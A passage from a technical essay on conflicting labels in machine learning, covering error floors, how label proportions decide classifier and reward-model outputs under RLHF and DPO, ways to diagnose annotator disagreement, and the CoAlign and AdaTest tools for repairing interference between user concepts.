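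This is a mild penalty, and theory suggests that it could be milder still. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a model's internal representation needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages, although trained models still deteriorate in practice. Giving each language some weights of its own also reduces interference, according to the review of earlier work in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). None of these experiments used concepts supplied by users, which overlap far more than languages do. Still, a classifier that starts from a large language model and adds a dozen concepts is probably well within its capacity. The risk is greater for a small classifier chosen because it is cheap to run.

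### The error floor

When users want different labels for the same input, no increase in size helps, because the classifier still returns one answer. Suppose that a share p of the users want label 1 and the rest want label 0. Answering 1 fails a share 1 − p of them, and answering 0 fails a share p. Any answer therefore fails at least

min(p, 1 − p)

of the users. With more than two possible labels, it fails at least 1 − max p, where max p is the share who want the most popular label. The average of this quantity over all inputs is the error floor.

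For two users, the floor on error follows from the conflict rate c, the share of jointly labelled inputs that they label differently. Wherever their labels differ, the classifier is wrong for at least one of them. Their error rates on the jointly labelled inputs therefore add up to at least c, so the average is at least c/2. The higher rate is at least the average, so the worse-served user's error rate is also at least c/2.

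Suppose two users label the same 1,000 inputs and disagree on 120, a conflict rate of 12%. Any answer the classifier gives on those 120 inputs will be wrong according to at least one user. If it divides these errors equally, each user gets 60 wrong answers, an error rate of 6%. If it always matches the first user's labels, the error rates are 0% and 12%. The average is 6% in both cases, so a developer who only minimises the average has no reason to prefer the equal division. The highest possible average accuracy on these inputs is 94%, and once a model reaches it, further training can only move errors from one user to the other.

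The floor applies only to inputs that both users care about. If these 1,000 inputs are a tenth of what each user sends to the classifier, and the users have no conflicts on the rest, the floor across all their inputs is 0.6%.

The floor is hard to estimate when there are many users and few labels per input. Suppose that on every text a fifth of users would choose the less popular of two labels, so the true floor is 20%. If three random users label each text, all three will agree 52% of the time, and the observed minority share will average only 16%. Careless mistakes raise the estimate, because they look like disagreement.

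*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates this floor for GoEmotions, a dataset with about 3.4 annotators per text. With seven emotion categories, the estimates ranged from 25.8% to 39.1% depending on the statistical method. The most cautious method, which also subtracted likely mistakes, gave 19.7%. The only claim about the floor that held under every check was that at least about a third of a typical classifier's errors were unavoidable for any model predicting a randomly chosen annotator's label.

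### How label counts decide the answer

The floor limits how well a classifier can do, but the training data determine which user bears the errors. Take a linear model that has enough freedom to set its answer v on a disputed input separately. User A labels the input 2 in nA training examples, and user B labels it 0 in nB examples. Least squares minimises

nA(v − 2)² + nB · v²

Setting the derivative to zero gives v = 2nA/(nA + nB). With 30 labels from A and 10 from B, the model outputs 1.5, and it outputs the same with 300 and 100 because the ratio has not changed. B can move the output towards 0 only by adding labels proportionally faster than A. Khani and Ribeiro's proof that repairs eventually end no longer applies, because each user can keep responding to the other's additions.

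The compromise also changes the model's output on inputs that nobody disputes. In the earlier three-weight model, suppose that A and B disagree in this way about [0, 0, 1]. The model can still fit the labels for [1, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 1] exactly, with weights [v, 2 − v, v], where v is its output on [0, 0, 1]. If only B had labelled [0, 0, 1], the model would output 0 on [1, 0, 0]. With 30 labels from A and 10 from B, it outputs 1.5, even though neither user has labelled [1, 0, 0].

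Most classifiers output probabilities and minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error. If a share p of the labels on an input are 1, and the model gives label 1 the probability q, the expected loss is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

The expected loss is smallest when the model's output q equals p, the fraction of labels that are 1. If A gives 30 labels of 1 and B gives 10 labels of 0, the model learns to output 0.75, which reflects the split. The usual threshold of 0.5 then converts this to label 1, and B's labels no longer affect the answer. A 51–49 split and a 99–1 split produce the same label. Even before the threshold, 0.75 is ambiguous, because a model can also output it when all users agree but there is too little data to predict their answer confidently.

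Training on the full distribution of labels does not remove the conflict if the system still has to choose one label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested this on HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators marked each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on majority labels had an accuracy of 80.1% on posts where they agreed and 57.9% on posts where they disagreed. Training on soft labels, which keep the distribution of the three votes, gave nearly the same accuracies, 80.2% and 57.7%. Soft labels did lower the model's average confidence from 0.71 to 0.65 when it was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive.

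Muhumuza and colleagues also gave each of 106 annotators a separate output layer and averaged the layers' predictions. Accuracy on split posts fell to 54.5%, and the model matched a minority annotator on only about 31% of those posts, similar to the other models. Averaging removed the differences that the separate layers might have preserved. These accuracies compare the model with the majority label, so they don't measure the floor directly. A model that predicted every majority vote correctly would score 100% but still disagree with one of the three annotators on every post with a two-to-one vote.

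### What learning theory guarantees when users disagree

Multi-distribution learning is a version of collaborative learning theory in which different users may label the same input differently. It treats each user as a distribution over labelled inputs and measures success by the error rate of the worst-served user. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) points out that this makes it a form of minimax fairness between groups.

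*Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) defines OPT as the lowest error that any permitted classifier can reach on its worst user. If OPT is zero, the setting is *realizable*, and k users need on the order of (d + k)/ε labels, as before. If OPT is above zero, the setting is *agnostic*. The users then need on the order of (d + k)/ε² labels, and the guaranteed error rises from ε to OPT + ε. In the earlier example, with 100 users and ε = 5%, this is about 440,000 labels instead of 22,000. More labels reduce ε but not OPT, which is at least 6% for the two users with 120 conflicts.

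Choosing more carefully which inputs to label doesn't entirely avoid the need for extra labels. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, proves that the number of labels must include a term of order kν/ε² for learners that must return one of the permitted classifiers, where ν is the best achievable worst-user error. A positive ν doesn't prove that users disagree, because it can also come from labelling mistakes or from a model that is too small, like the classifier that scored single words.

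Disagreement also makes the computation harder. Existing algorithms for the agnostic case return a randomised classifier, which picks one of several classifiers at random. With two users, a coin toss on each of the 120 disputed inputs gives both an expected error of 6%. A fixed classifier can do equally well by matching each user's labels on 60 of those inputs. But when many pairs of users dispute different, overlapping sets of inputs, a fixed classifier has to divide all those sets fairly at once. Larsen and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can do this in general. Their proof relies on users who give opposite labels to the same inputs. If all users' labels for any given input follow the same distribution, this hardness result does not apply, and the paper gives an efficient way to turn a randomised classifier into a fixed one.

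### The same conflict in preference data

Chatbot developers face this problem when they train on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. Training a single reward model assumes that one scoring function is correct for everyone, so two people who prefer opposite answers have a literal disagreement.

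Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result for this method. Cross-entropy training leads the reward model to the average of all groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. If φ* are the parameters it learns and φᵤ* are those that would suit group u, then

‖φ* − φᵤ*‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

Here η(u) is the group's share, ε measures how much its preferences differ from those of other groups, and D bounds the size of the features. The gap is widest for small and unusual groups. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so collecting more comparisons in the same proportions can't close the gap. A second theorem extends the result to the chatbot trained on these rewards.

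To test this, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences and varied the groups' relative sizes. The table gives the reward model's accuracy in predicting each group's choices.

| Ratio of users in the two groups | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
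| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A 2:1 ratio was enough to push the smaller group's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. As in the least-squares example, the proportions of the data determined which group's answer the model learned.

Their proposed alternative learns a separate reward model for each group and trains the chatbot at each step to improve the reward of the group it currently serves worst. In one experiment, 80% of the simulated users wanted film reviews with a positive tone and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced positive, short ones. Since a review can be both, this conflict was closer to interference than to literal disagreement. The theorem shows that one averaged reward misrepresents the groups, but it doesn't rule out a single chatbot that pleases both.

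Those experiments used simulated users. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied real annotators in two existing datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as split if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split. In samples of the split pairs, they found that a split often had several causes. Differences over length played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs respectively, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. Most of the splits were thus matters of taste or interpretation.

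The reward models did not reflect these splits. If they had, the two answers' scores would have been closer on split pairs than on agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUC for telling strongly split pairs from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. Models that give each answer a single score reached only 0.40 to 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of just the majority's. A single score per answer can't distinguish two answers that everybody finds equally good from two that divide people sharply. Training on every label should in principle teach a model the split, but with only a few annotators per pair, the model has to predict from little evidence which new pairs will be divisive.

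Models that predict a range of scores for each answer did better, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.65. On MultiPref, the best of them also predicted which answer people preferred as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%). Language models acting as judges had the same fault as the single-score models. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner in 73.8% of pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of pairs on which they agreed.

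In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) analysed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They show that when users' preferences differ, DPO ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the probability that a random user prefers the answer to a random alternative from the dataset. The ranking can therefore depend on which alternatives the developer happened to include, as well as on the number of labels from each group.

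In one of their examples, half the users value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average value, 5. If the third answer makes up 2% of the dataset, DPO ranks the second answer highest. If it makes up 4%, DPO ranks the first answer highest, although nobody's opinion has changed. The ranking would change this way even with unlimited data.

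The Borda count can also favour an answer that few people want. Suppose that one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. DPO then chooses medium-length summaries, although long and short ones both have a higher average value. Shirali and colleagues found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The option that the Borda count ranked first was only the second or third choice of each political group.

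They argue for maximising the average reward across users, and prove that nobody can learn this average from anonymous comparisons, so the developer needs some record of which labels came from the same person or type of person. They also reject Chakraborty and colleagues' rule of helping the worst-served group, because comparisons show only how much better one answer is than another for the same person. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would leave every comparison the same but could change which group appears worst off. This objection is weaker for a classifier, because users' error rates are on a common scale.

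### Adding the user to the input

All these limits apply to a model that must treat the same text the same way for everyone. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that much of the conflict comes from leaving out who is asking and why. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, an averaged model will serve the 60%, even though a chatbot could give each person the style they prefer.

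Formally, the function f(x) becomes f(x, u), where u is the user. The court ruling on gay marriage is then a different input when classified for a supporter than when classified for an opponent, and each input can have its own correct label. In the least-squares example, a feature equal to 1 for A and 0 for B would let the model answer 2 to one and 0 to the other. The error floor for the pair falls to zero, which leaves only a learning problem. Context can also resolve a conflict. Some of the split pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined had prompts with several reasonable interpretations, and one more sentence from the person asking might have settled which answer was better.

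This requires the system to know the user or the context when it answers, and Shirali and colleagues note that it often does not. They add that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, and Gârbacea would likewise keep some safety limits the same for everyone. This approach also requires that different users can receive different outcomes. A sentiment score can differ between readers, but when a forum deletes a comment, it disappears for everyone, including the people who wanted to keep it.

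## Finding out which kind of conflict you have

A developer usually notices a conflict when accuracy falls on one user's examples after another user has added theirs. Five tests help to tell whether the cause is interference, literal disagreement, a careless label or an unclear instruction, starting with those that need only the users' answers:

1. Both users label the same inputs, without seeing each other's answers.
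2. Some days later, each user labels a sample of these inputs again, with the earlier answers hidden.
3. The developer adds missing context or clarifies the question, and the users label the disputed inputs once more.
4. The developer compares each user's local model with the global model, and with the global model as it was before the other user's labels went in.
5. The developer adds labels chosen to expose a shortcut, retrains, and measures both users' error rates on inputs kept out of training.

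| Test | Interference | Literal disagreement | Slip | Unclear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both users label the same input | Same label | Different labels | Different labels | Different labels |
| Each user answers again later | Both keep their label | Both keep their label | One user usually changes | Users may keep their labels or waver |
| Users get context or a clearer question | No change | Labels still differ | A careful second look usually ends the conflict | Labels converge |
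| Local models against the global model | Local models match both users, global model doesn't | Each local model matches its own user, global model fails at least one | Local model often contradicts the mistaken label | Each local model follows its user's reading |
| Targeted labels and retraining | Both users' errors fall | One user's errors fall as the other's rise | Conflict ends once the user corrects the label | Little gain until users relabel |

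For example, the global model labels the sentence "I love Islam" neutral. If both users label it positive, the model is wrong for both, and targeted labels should fix it. If the first user labels it neutral, she may have made a mistake, so the developer asks again after a few days. If she repeats her answer, the developer asks what she took the question to mean. She may have been judging whether the sentence insults anyone, and if so, a clearer question will resolve the conflict. If she understood the question and still wants the sentence scored as neutral, the disagreement is literal.

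Interference is a change caused by the other user's labels, so it helps to test the earlier version of the global model, from before those labels arrived. If that version made the same mistake, the model had never learned the first user's concept properly. If the users agree but targeted labels can't lower both error rates, the model may be too small for both concepts.

Missing answers can look like disagreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines three people's emotion labels for 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One of the three labelled only 184 of them. That annotator's agreement with one of the others, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 across the whole book and 0.39 on the 184 passages alone. Part of the rise came from the choice of passages, since the other two annotators also agreed more on those.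 A labelling form should therefore record a blank, "none of these" and "can't tell" as different answers.

### Asking the same person twice

One round of labels can't separate lasting disagreement from noise, even with unlimited data. Suppose many people each answer a yes–no question once, anonymously, and half say yes. Everyone may have guessed, or half may firmly believe yes and the other half no, or everyone may have wanted to answer "neither", which wasn't an option. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that these situations produce the same data. Asking the same people twice identifies the lasting disagreement, and adding a "neither" option shows how many people wanted it.

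To see why, write yes as +1 and no as −1. Let m be a person's average answer if she could answer the same question afresh many times, so that m is +1 for someone who always says yes and 0 for someone who guesses. Let μ be the average of m over all people and τ (tau) its variance, which measures lasting disagreement. Two answers Y₁ and Y₂ differ with probability (1 − E[Y₁Y₂])/2. The expected product is μ² for two people chosen at random and μ² + τ for one person who answers twice. Subtracting gives

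P(two people differ) − P(one person changes her answer) = τ/2

If everyone guesses, both probabilities are 50% and τ is 0. If half the people are firmly for and half firmly against, the probabilities are 50% and 0%, and τ is 1.

A similar subtraction estimates the lasting disagreement between two particular users. Their conflict rate minus their average rate of self-contradiction equals the average of (m₁ − m₂)²/4 over the inputs. For each input, this term is 1 if they hold firm opposite views and 0 if they lean the same way equally. The earlier pair disagreed on 120 of 1,000 inputs. If each of them also changes 50 answers in a second round, their lasting disagreement is 12% − 5% = 7%, or about 70 inputs. Their own inconsistency is enough to explain the other 50 conflicts.

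The calculation assumes that users answer afresh the second time. A user who remembers her first answer and repeats it will seem more certain than she is, which inflates the lasting part. The rate of self-contradiction also has to come from a random sample of inputs, including those on which the users agreed. A developer who repeats only the disputed inputs will find users less consistent than they generally are. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that annotators scoring texts for subjectivity changed their scores most where they had first differed most. When two of them scored 250 texts again, the correlation between them rose to 0.678, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores.

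People contradict themselves often enough for this to matter. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators judge rhetorical contrasts in research papers, with 80 repeats hidden among the items. One annotator changed 24% of the repeated labels and the other 16%. Weak preferences are especially unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. Where they had first called one answer only "slightly better", their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgements. Before treating a conflict as serious, it helps to ask users how strongly they feel about the label.

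Labels can also drift over a long project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded when each of three students labelled the same 3,555 tweets in Setswana. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart. Two of the students also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which suggests that they were reading less carefully. The delay may not have caused the lower agreement, since the longest delays came near the end of term, and students who label a tweet in the same minute may be sitting together. Still, having both users label the shared inputs in the same week is an easy precaution.

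When a classifier is meant to follow particular users, it makes more sense to set aside the inputs on which a user changes their answer than to give that user less weight. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of what different people want a robot to do, repeated 20 of 1,800 scenarios and gave less weight to participants whose answers changed. Discounting inconsistent people can alter the result considerably. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so it did not average out.

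A stable answer also doesn't prove that two users disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both will repeat their answers reliably, because each is answering a different question. Rewording the question, or asking the users what they took it to mean, can reveal this. But if the developer's clarification dictates the answer, as in "label professions of faith positive", both users may comply, and the first user's own concept will disappear from the data.

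### Asking people to judge the labels

Some mistakes are stable too. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives the example of someone who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it. This person will call the same sarcastic remark inoffensive every time, and may see the mistake only when asked to defend the label.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used such a review as a second round of annotation in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators first labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither, and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. This produced 1,933 labels with reasons. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their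 own reason.

One item asked whether newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5, given that the price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. An annotator chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents, not dollars. Two colleagues accepted this reason, but the original annotator rejected it in the second round, so the label was an error.

Annotators rejected about 11% of their own labels, affecting 37.6% of the items. Removing these labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50. Agreement reached 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, though removing labels that others reject is bound to raise agreement. After annotators removed their own errors, each item still had 1.5 different labels on average, so error accounted for only part of the disagreement on these items, which earlier annotators had also disagreed about. Some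 of the rejected labels may not have been errors, because annotators could read each other's reasons and may have changed their minds.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* uses the same judgements to look for stable personal differences. Its model estimates how much a label's chance of being accepted depends on the item, the judge, and the pairing of labeller and judge. Items and judges mattered most, with standard deviations of 0.97 and 1.08 on the model's log-odds scale. The pairing also mattered, at 0.48, so certain annotators accepted each other's labels more often than the judge's general leniency would predict. Annotators were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, with odds about a third lower. Both results fit the idea that people hold different but consistent interpretations. The paper treats the pairing effect as evidence rather than proof, because a shared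 rule of thumb or shared training would produce it too. There were also few pairings to compare, since the study had only four annotators.

A disagreement can also disappear because both answers are right. When the annotators for *ToxiREX* reviewed their differences, this was the case for up to 34% of comments, depending on the question. One comment discussed whether an earthquake in Turkey was God's punishment and also criticised the president. One annotator chose harm to Muslim Turks as its main implication, while the others chose bad behaviour by the president or his government. The conflict arose because the form asked for a single main implication. This analysis covers only 47 English comments, and the annotators had already agreed on four preliminary questions about each, so the proportion could be quite different elsewhere.

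Users who review each other's labels should say whether each label is reasonable and, separately, whether they want a classifier to return it, because they may accept a label as reasonable without wanting that result themselves.

### Comparing the rules behind people's labels

When users dispute hundreds of inputs, the developer needs to know what those inputs have in common. Asking for explanations takes time, and people's explanations don't always match how they decide. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, infer each person's rules from their labels instead. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model and build it as follows:

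1. A language model lists words and phrases relevant to safety in a large dataset. Merging similar items, such as "bullets" and "gunpowder" into "ammunition", left 483 features.
2. Software marks which features each text contains, about ten on average. The features are factual, such as a mention of a weapon, and leave open whether the mention is harmful.
3. A simple model learns to predict one person's labels from these features. It treats a text as safe unless particular features occur. One version adds up weights that can't be negative, and another learns rules such as "unsafe if A and B occur together, or if C occurs".
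4. A comparison finds the features or rules that occur in one person's model but not in another's.

The models are easy to compare because they all use the same features. The comparison can still mislead, because a person who regularly overlooks a feature gets the same model as one who considers it harmless.

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They instructed GPT-4o to label texts in the role of "Alice", who treats weapons as safe, and then of "Bob", who treats drugs as safe. The features that occurred only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those that occurred only in Bob's all concerned weapons. This was an easy case because the labellers differed in one clear way and the dataset was about drugs, weapons and banned substances.

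They also modelled five AI labellers that had no such instructions. Pairs of these labellers disagreed on 10% to 20% of the texts. The policy models predicted each labeller's labels on new texts with 71% to 83% accuracy, and with 74% to 80% accuracy on a second dataset. The models were therefore wrong about as often as the labellers disagreed, or more often, even though they were meant to explain those disagreements. In a further test, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the features that a policy model relied on. The AI labeller and its policy model gave the same verdict on most of the edited texts, although some edits only added a disclaimer. A rule found this way is best used to choose examples to discuss with the users.

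The method gave more informative results on DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The raters had to judge whether the chatbot's reply was safe, and safety experts supplied reference labels. Oesterling and colleagues looked for rules that occurred in a rater's model but not in one trained on the experts' labels. Some raters had misread the task and called a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, even when the reply was harmless. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these objections to a policy that didn't specify how to treat such replies.

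They then trained a model on the majority label within each demographic group. The model for millennials had a rule, absent from the model for older raters, that covered a conversation in which the chatbot answered someone who believed the Earth was flat kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Another rule distinguished raters with a college education, who considered it unsafe to suggest tea for a cough, from those with a high school education or less. Most groups had rules that identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

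So changing the subject counts as a gap in the policy in one analysis and as a difference in values between generations in the other. Oesterling and colleagues warn that the two often overlap, because clarifying a policy usually means choosing between values. If a developer rules that changing the subject is safe, hired raters can follow the rule even if they think it is wrong. The models show what people disagree about but not why, and Oesterling and colleagues make no causal claims about demographic groups. The models had only 350 conversations to learn from, so some of their rules may depend on very few examples.

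Models of individual people can fail badly at predicting where those people will disagree. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) tested models that predicted which values each of four annotators would see behind an argument, and flagged the argument as disputed if the predictions differed. Success was measured by the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the disputed arguments and raises few false alarms. The best of these methods scored 0.36, below the 0.51 of random guessing. Models trained directly to predict disagreement scored 0.65 to 0.80. The comparison somewhat favours the direct models, because the researchers could balance those models' training data by adding paraphrases, but the gap is wide. So when two users' local models differ, that is a good reason to ask the users whether they disagree, but it can't replace their answers.

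### Predicting a conflict before training

If joint labels are available early enough, they may show in advance whether one model can serve both users. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested this idea on chatbots, with objectives in place of users. They paired helpfulness with a second quality, such as correctness or brevity, and measured the conflict rate, here the share of answer pairs in which the two objectives favour different answers. They also scored a chatbot's answers on both qualities before preference training and calculated the correlation between the two scores. Then they trained models with different weights on the two objectives and checked when both scores improved.

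| Dataset | Second objective | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both scores improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Correctness | 0.027 | 0.981 | All |
| HelpSteer | Coherence | 0.067 | 0.911 | All |
| HelpSteer | Complexity | 0.202 | 0.095 | Two of five |
| HelpSteer | Longer answers | 0.226 | −0.162 | One |
| HelpSteer | Shorter answers | 0.774 | 0.162 | None |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | 0.164 | 0.879 | None |
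| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 0.181 | 0.854 | None |
| UltraFeedback | Truthfulness | 0.192 | 0.810 | None |

On HelpSteer, where people scored the answers, the conflict rate predicted the outcome well. But there is less evidence than the number of rows suggests, because the results for longer and shorter answers use the same comparisons in opposite directions (0.774 is 1 − 0.226). On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the answers, the prediction failed. The conflict rates were moderate and the correlations high, yet the score on the second objective fell at every weight.

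Length and repetition seem to explain part of this failure. The models trained on UltraFeedback produced answers of up to about 970 words, and nearly all of these repeated at least one four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with limits on repetition, their average length fell by 59% and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, closer to what the correlations had predicted. The same change hardly affected the HelpSteer scores. It also altered the wording and content of the answers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the answers had improved or the scoring model had merely penalised repetition. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once and used fairly small language models, so developers can't use the rates in the table as thresholds elsewhere.

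A conflict rate has a more definite meaning for a classifier than for a chatbot. Every lasting conflict adds to a classifier's error floor, whereas a chatbot can write a new answer that does well on both objectives, even if they favoured different answers in the training data. But a low conflict rate does not prevent interference, because users who agree on every input they both label can still disturb each other's concepts.

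## Removing interference with a separate small model for each concept

Repairing interference requires labels for inputs on which the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers. In the three-weight model, the equations showed which input was missing, but nobody can find such inputs by inspecting a neural network's weights. Users rarely think of sentences that expose a shortcut, because the shortcut fits every sentence they had in mind. Khani and Ribeiro designed CoAlign to find these inputs by comparing the global model with each concept's local model.

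### AdaTest, the tool before CoAlign

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, had already used a language model to write the inputs. In their tool, AdaTest, a user starts with a few tests. Each test pairs an input with what the classifier should or should not return. For example, the classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. GPT-3 receives about seven of these tests and writes many similar ones. AdaTest runs them through the classifier and puts the most likely failures at the top of a list. The user reviews only those and keeps the valid ones, which AdaTest includes in later prompts to GPT-3.

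The suggestions drift towards the classifier's mistakes. For one participant's first test, "This is not good", the classifier's confidence in a positive label was 0. Three tests later, it was 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

The user then fine-tunes the classifier on the failures (trains it further from its current weights) and searches for new failures. The second search matters because repairs tend to overcorrect. After Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a sentiment classifier on neutral statements about immigration, it often returned "neutral" for opinionated ones too, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban". They found and removed such shortcuts through further rounds of testing.

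Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool based on sentence templates. In a repair experiment on Quora question pairs, Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a model on about 250 AdaTest labels from six topics. Error rates fell from above 20% to below 20% on 11 topics, and no topic's error rate rose from below 20% to above it. But AdaTest has no model of what each user wants, and Khani and Ribeiro point out that it doesn't address interference between concepts.

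### The loop for a single concept

CoAlign adds a local model to this search:

1. The user supplies a few examples of the concept and labels them.
2. The program trains a local model on these labels. The global model has so far learned the base data and the concepts of earlier users.
3. GPT-3 receives several of the user's examples and writes new inputs of the same kind. Examples on which the local and global models differ have a higher chance of entering the prompt.
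4. The program picks a batch of the new inputs, again favouring those on which the models differ. The user rejects any that fall outside the concept and labels the rest.
5. After several batches, both models train on the enlarged set of labels, continuing from their current weights to save time.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the models no longer differ on the new inputs.

In steps 3 and 4, the chance of choosing an input x is proportional to

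|f̂(x) − f̂ᵢ(x)|

where f̂ is the global model and f̂ᵢ is the local model for concept i. Suppose the global model gives a sentence a 90% probability of being negative and the local model gives it 20%. The program is then seven times as likely to choose it as a sentence with probabilities of 60% and 50%.

Each label on such an input corrects whichever model was wrong. In a pilot study, one participant worked on a sentiment classifier's treatment of Islam. The seed examples included "Alice practices Islam" as neutral and "Lewis is a terrorist" as negative, and the global model already labelled all of them correctly. In the first round, however, the global model labelled "Alice practices Islam daily" as negative, and the local model labelled "Alice is a radical Islamist" as neutral. The participant counted both labels as errors.

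A few labels are enough to train a useful local model because the right rule is usually simpler within one concept than across all inputs. Khani and Ribeiro illustrate this with a drawing in which the base model gets a concept right except in one small corner, which random sampling would rarely hit. A local model fitted to a handful of points gets that corner right, so the search can target inputs where the two models disagree.

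The search depends on which inputs GPT-3 can reach. Its new inputs mostly stay inside the concept when the prompt contains many examples, and range more widely when it contains few. Khani and Ribeiro require the concept to be connected, meaning that GPT-3 can get from any input in the concept to any other through steps that all stay inside it. If someone starts with English sentences about Islam but also cares about Hindi sentences about Hinduism, a weak generator might never reach the Hindi sentences.

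The stopping rule has the same weakness, because generated inputs aren't a random sample from the concept. If they were, 300 in a row without a difference would show with 95% confidence that the true rate of difference is below about 1%. A developer still needs a separate test set, preferably of texts that people send to the classifier.

False agreement, where both models make the same mistake, is harder to detect. If the user in the religion example has labelled only neutral sentences, her local model and the global model may both label "I love Islam" neutral, so comparing them wouldn't select that sentence for her to label. CoAlign therefore also picks some inputs on which the models agree, and does so less often as the local model becomes more reliable. Most of the user's labels for these inputs will match the models' predictions, but a few will reveal mistakes that both models make.

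### Checking everyone else's concepts

When a user finishes, CoAlign checks the new global model against the local models of all earlier concepts. It repeats the same loop for each one, requesting labels only where a new disagreement appears. In the religion example, the second user's local model labels "I love Islam" positive, but the global model now labels it neutral. This disagreement reveals the shortcut that the first user's local model shared with the global model.

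Khani and Ribeiro compare this to regression testing, in which programmers rerun all their old tests after every change to their software. Old tests cover only the inputs that someone wrote down. A local model can also check sentences that nobody has labelled, although it will sometimes be wrong and raise a false alarm.

In practice, the user whose concept is affected should label the new sentences, although the choice of user would make no difference if there were one true function. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked 24 people, half of them progressive and half conservative, to write harmless political statements that a toxicity classifier wrongly flagged. Each participant wrote statements for both sides, in random order. Raters from the side a statement was written for were half as likely to say they might post it if its writer came from the other side than if the writer came from their own. A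 newcomer who approves changes to someone else's concept could easily make similar misjudgements.

CoAlign treats the base model as one more user. The base data are usually too large for retraining after every change, so CoAlign trains on only the base examples where the original and current models differ most. These examples already have labels, so nobody has to label them. But any mistakes in those labels go back into training, and the religion example began with a mistake learned from the base data.

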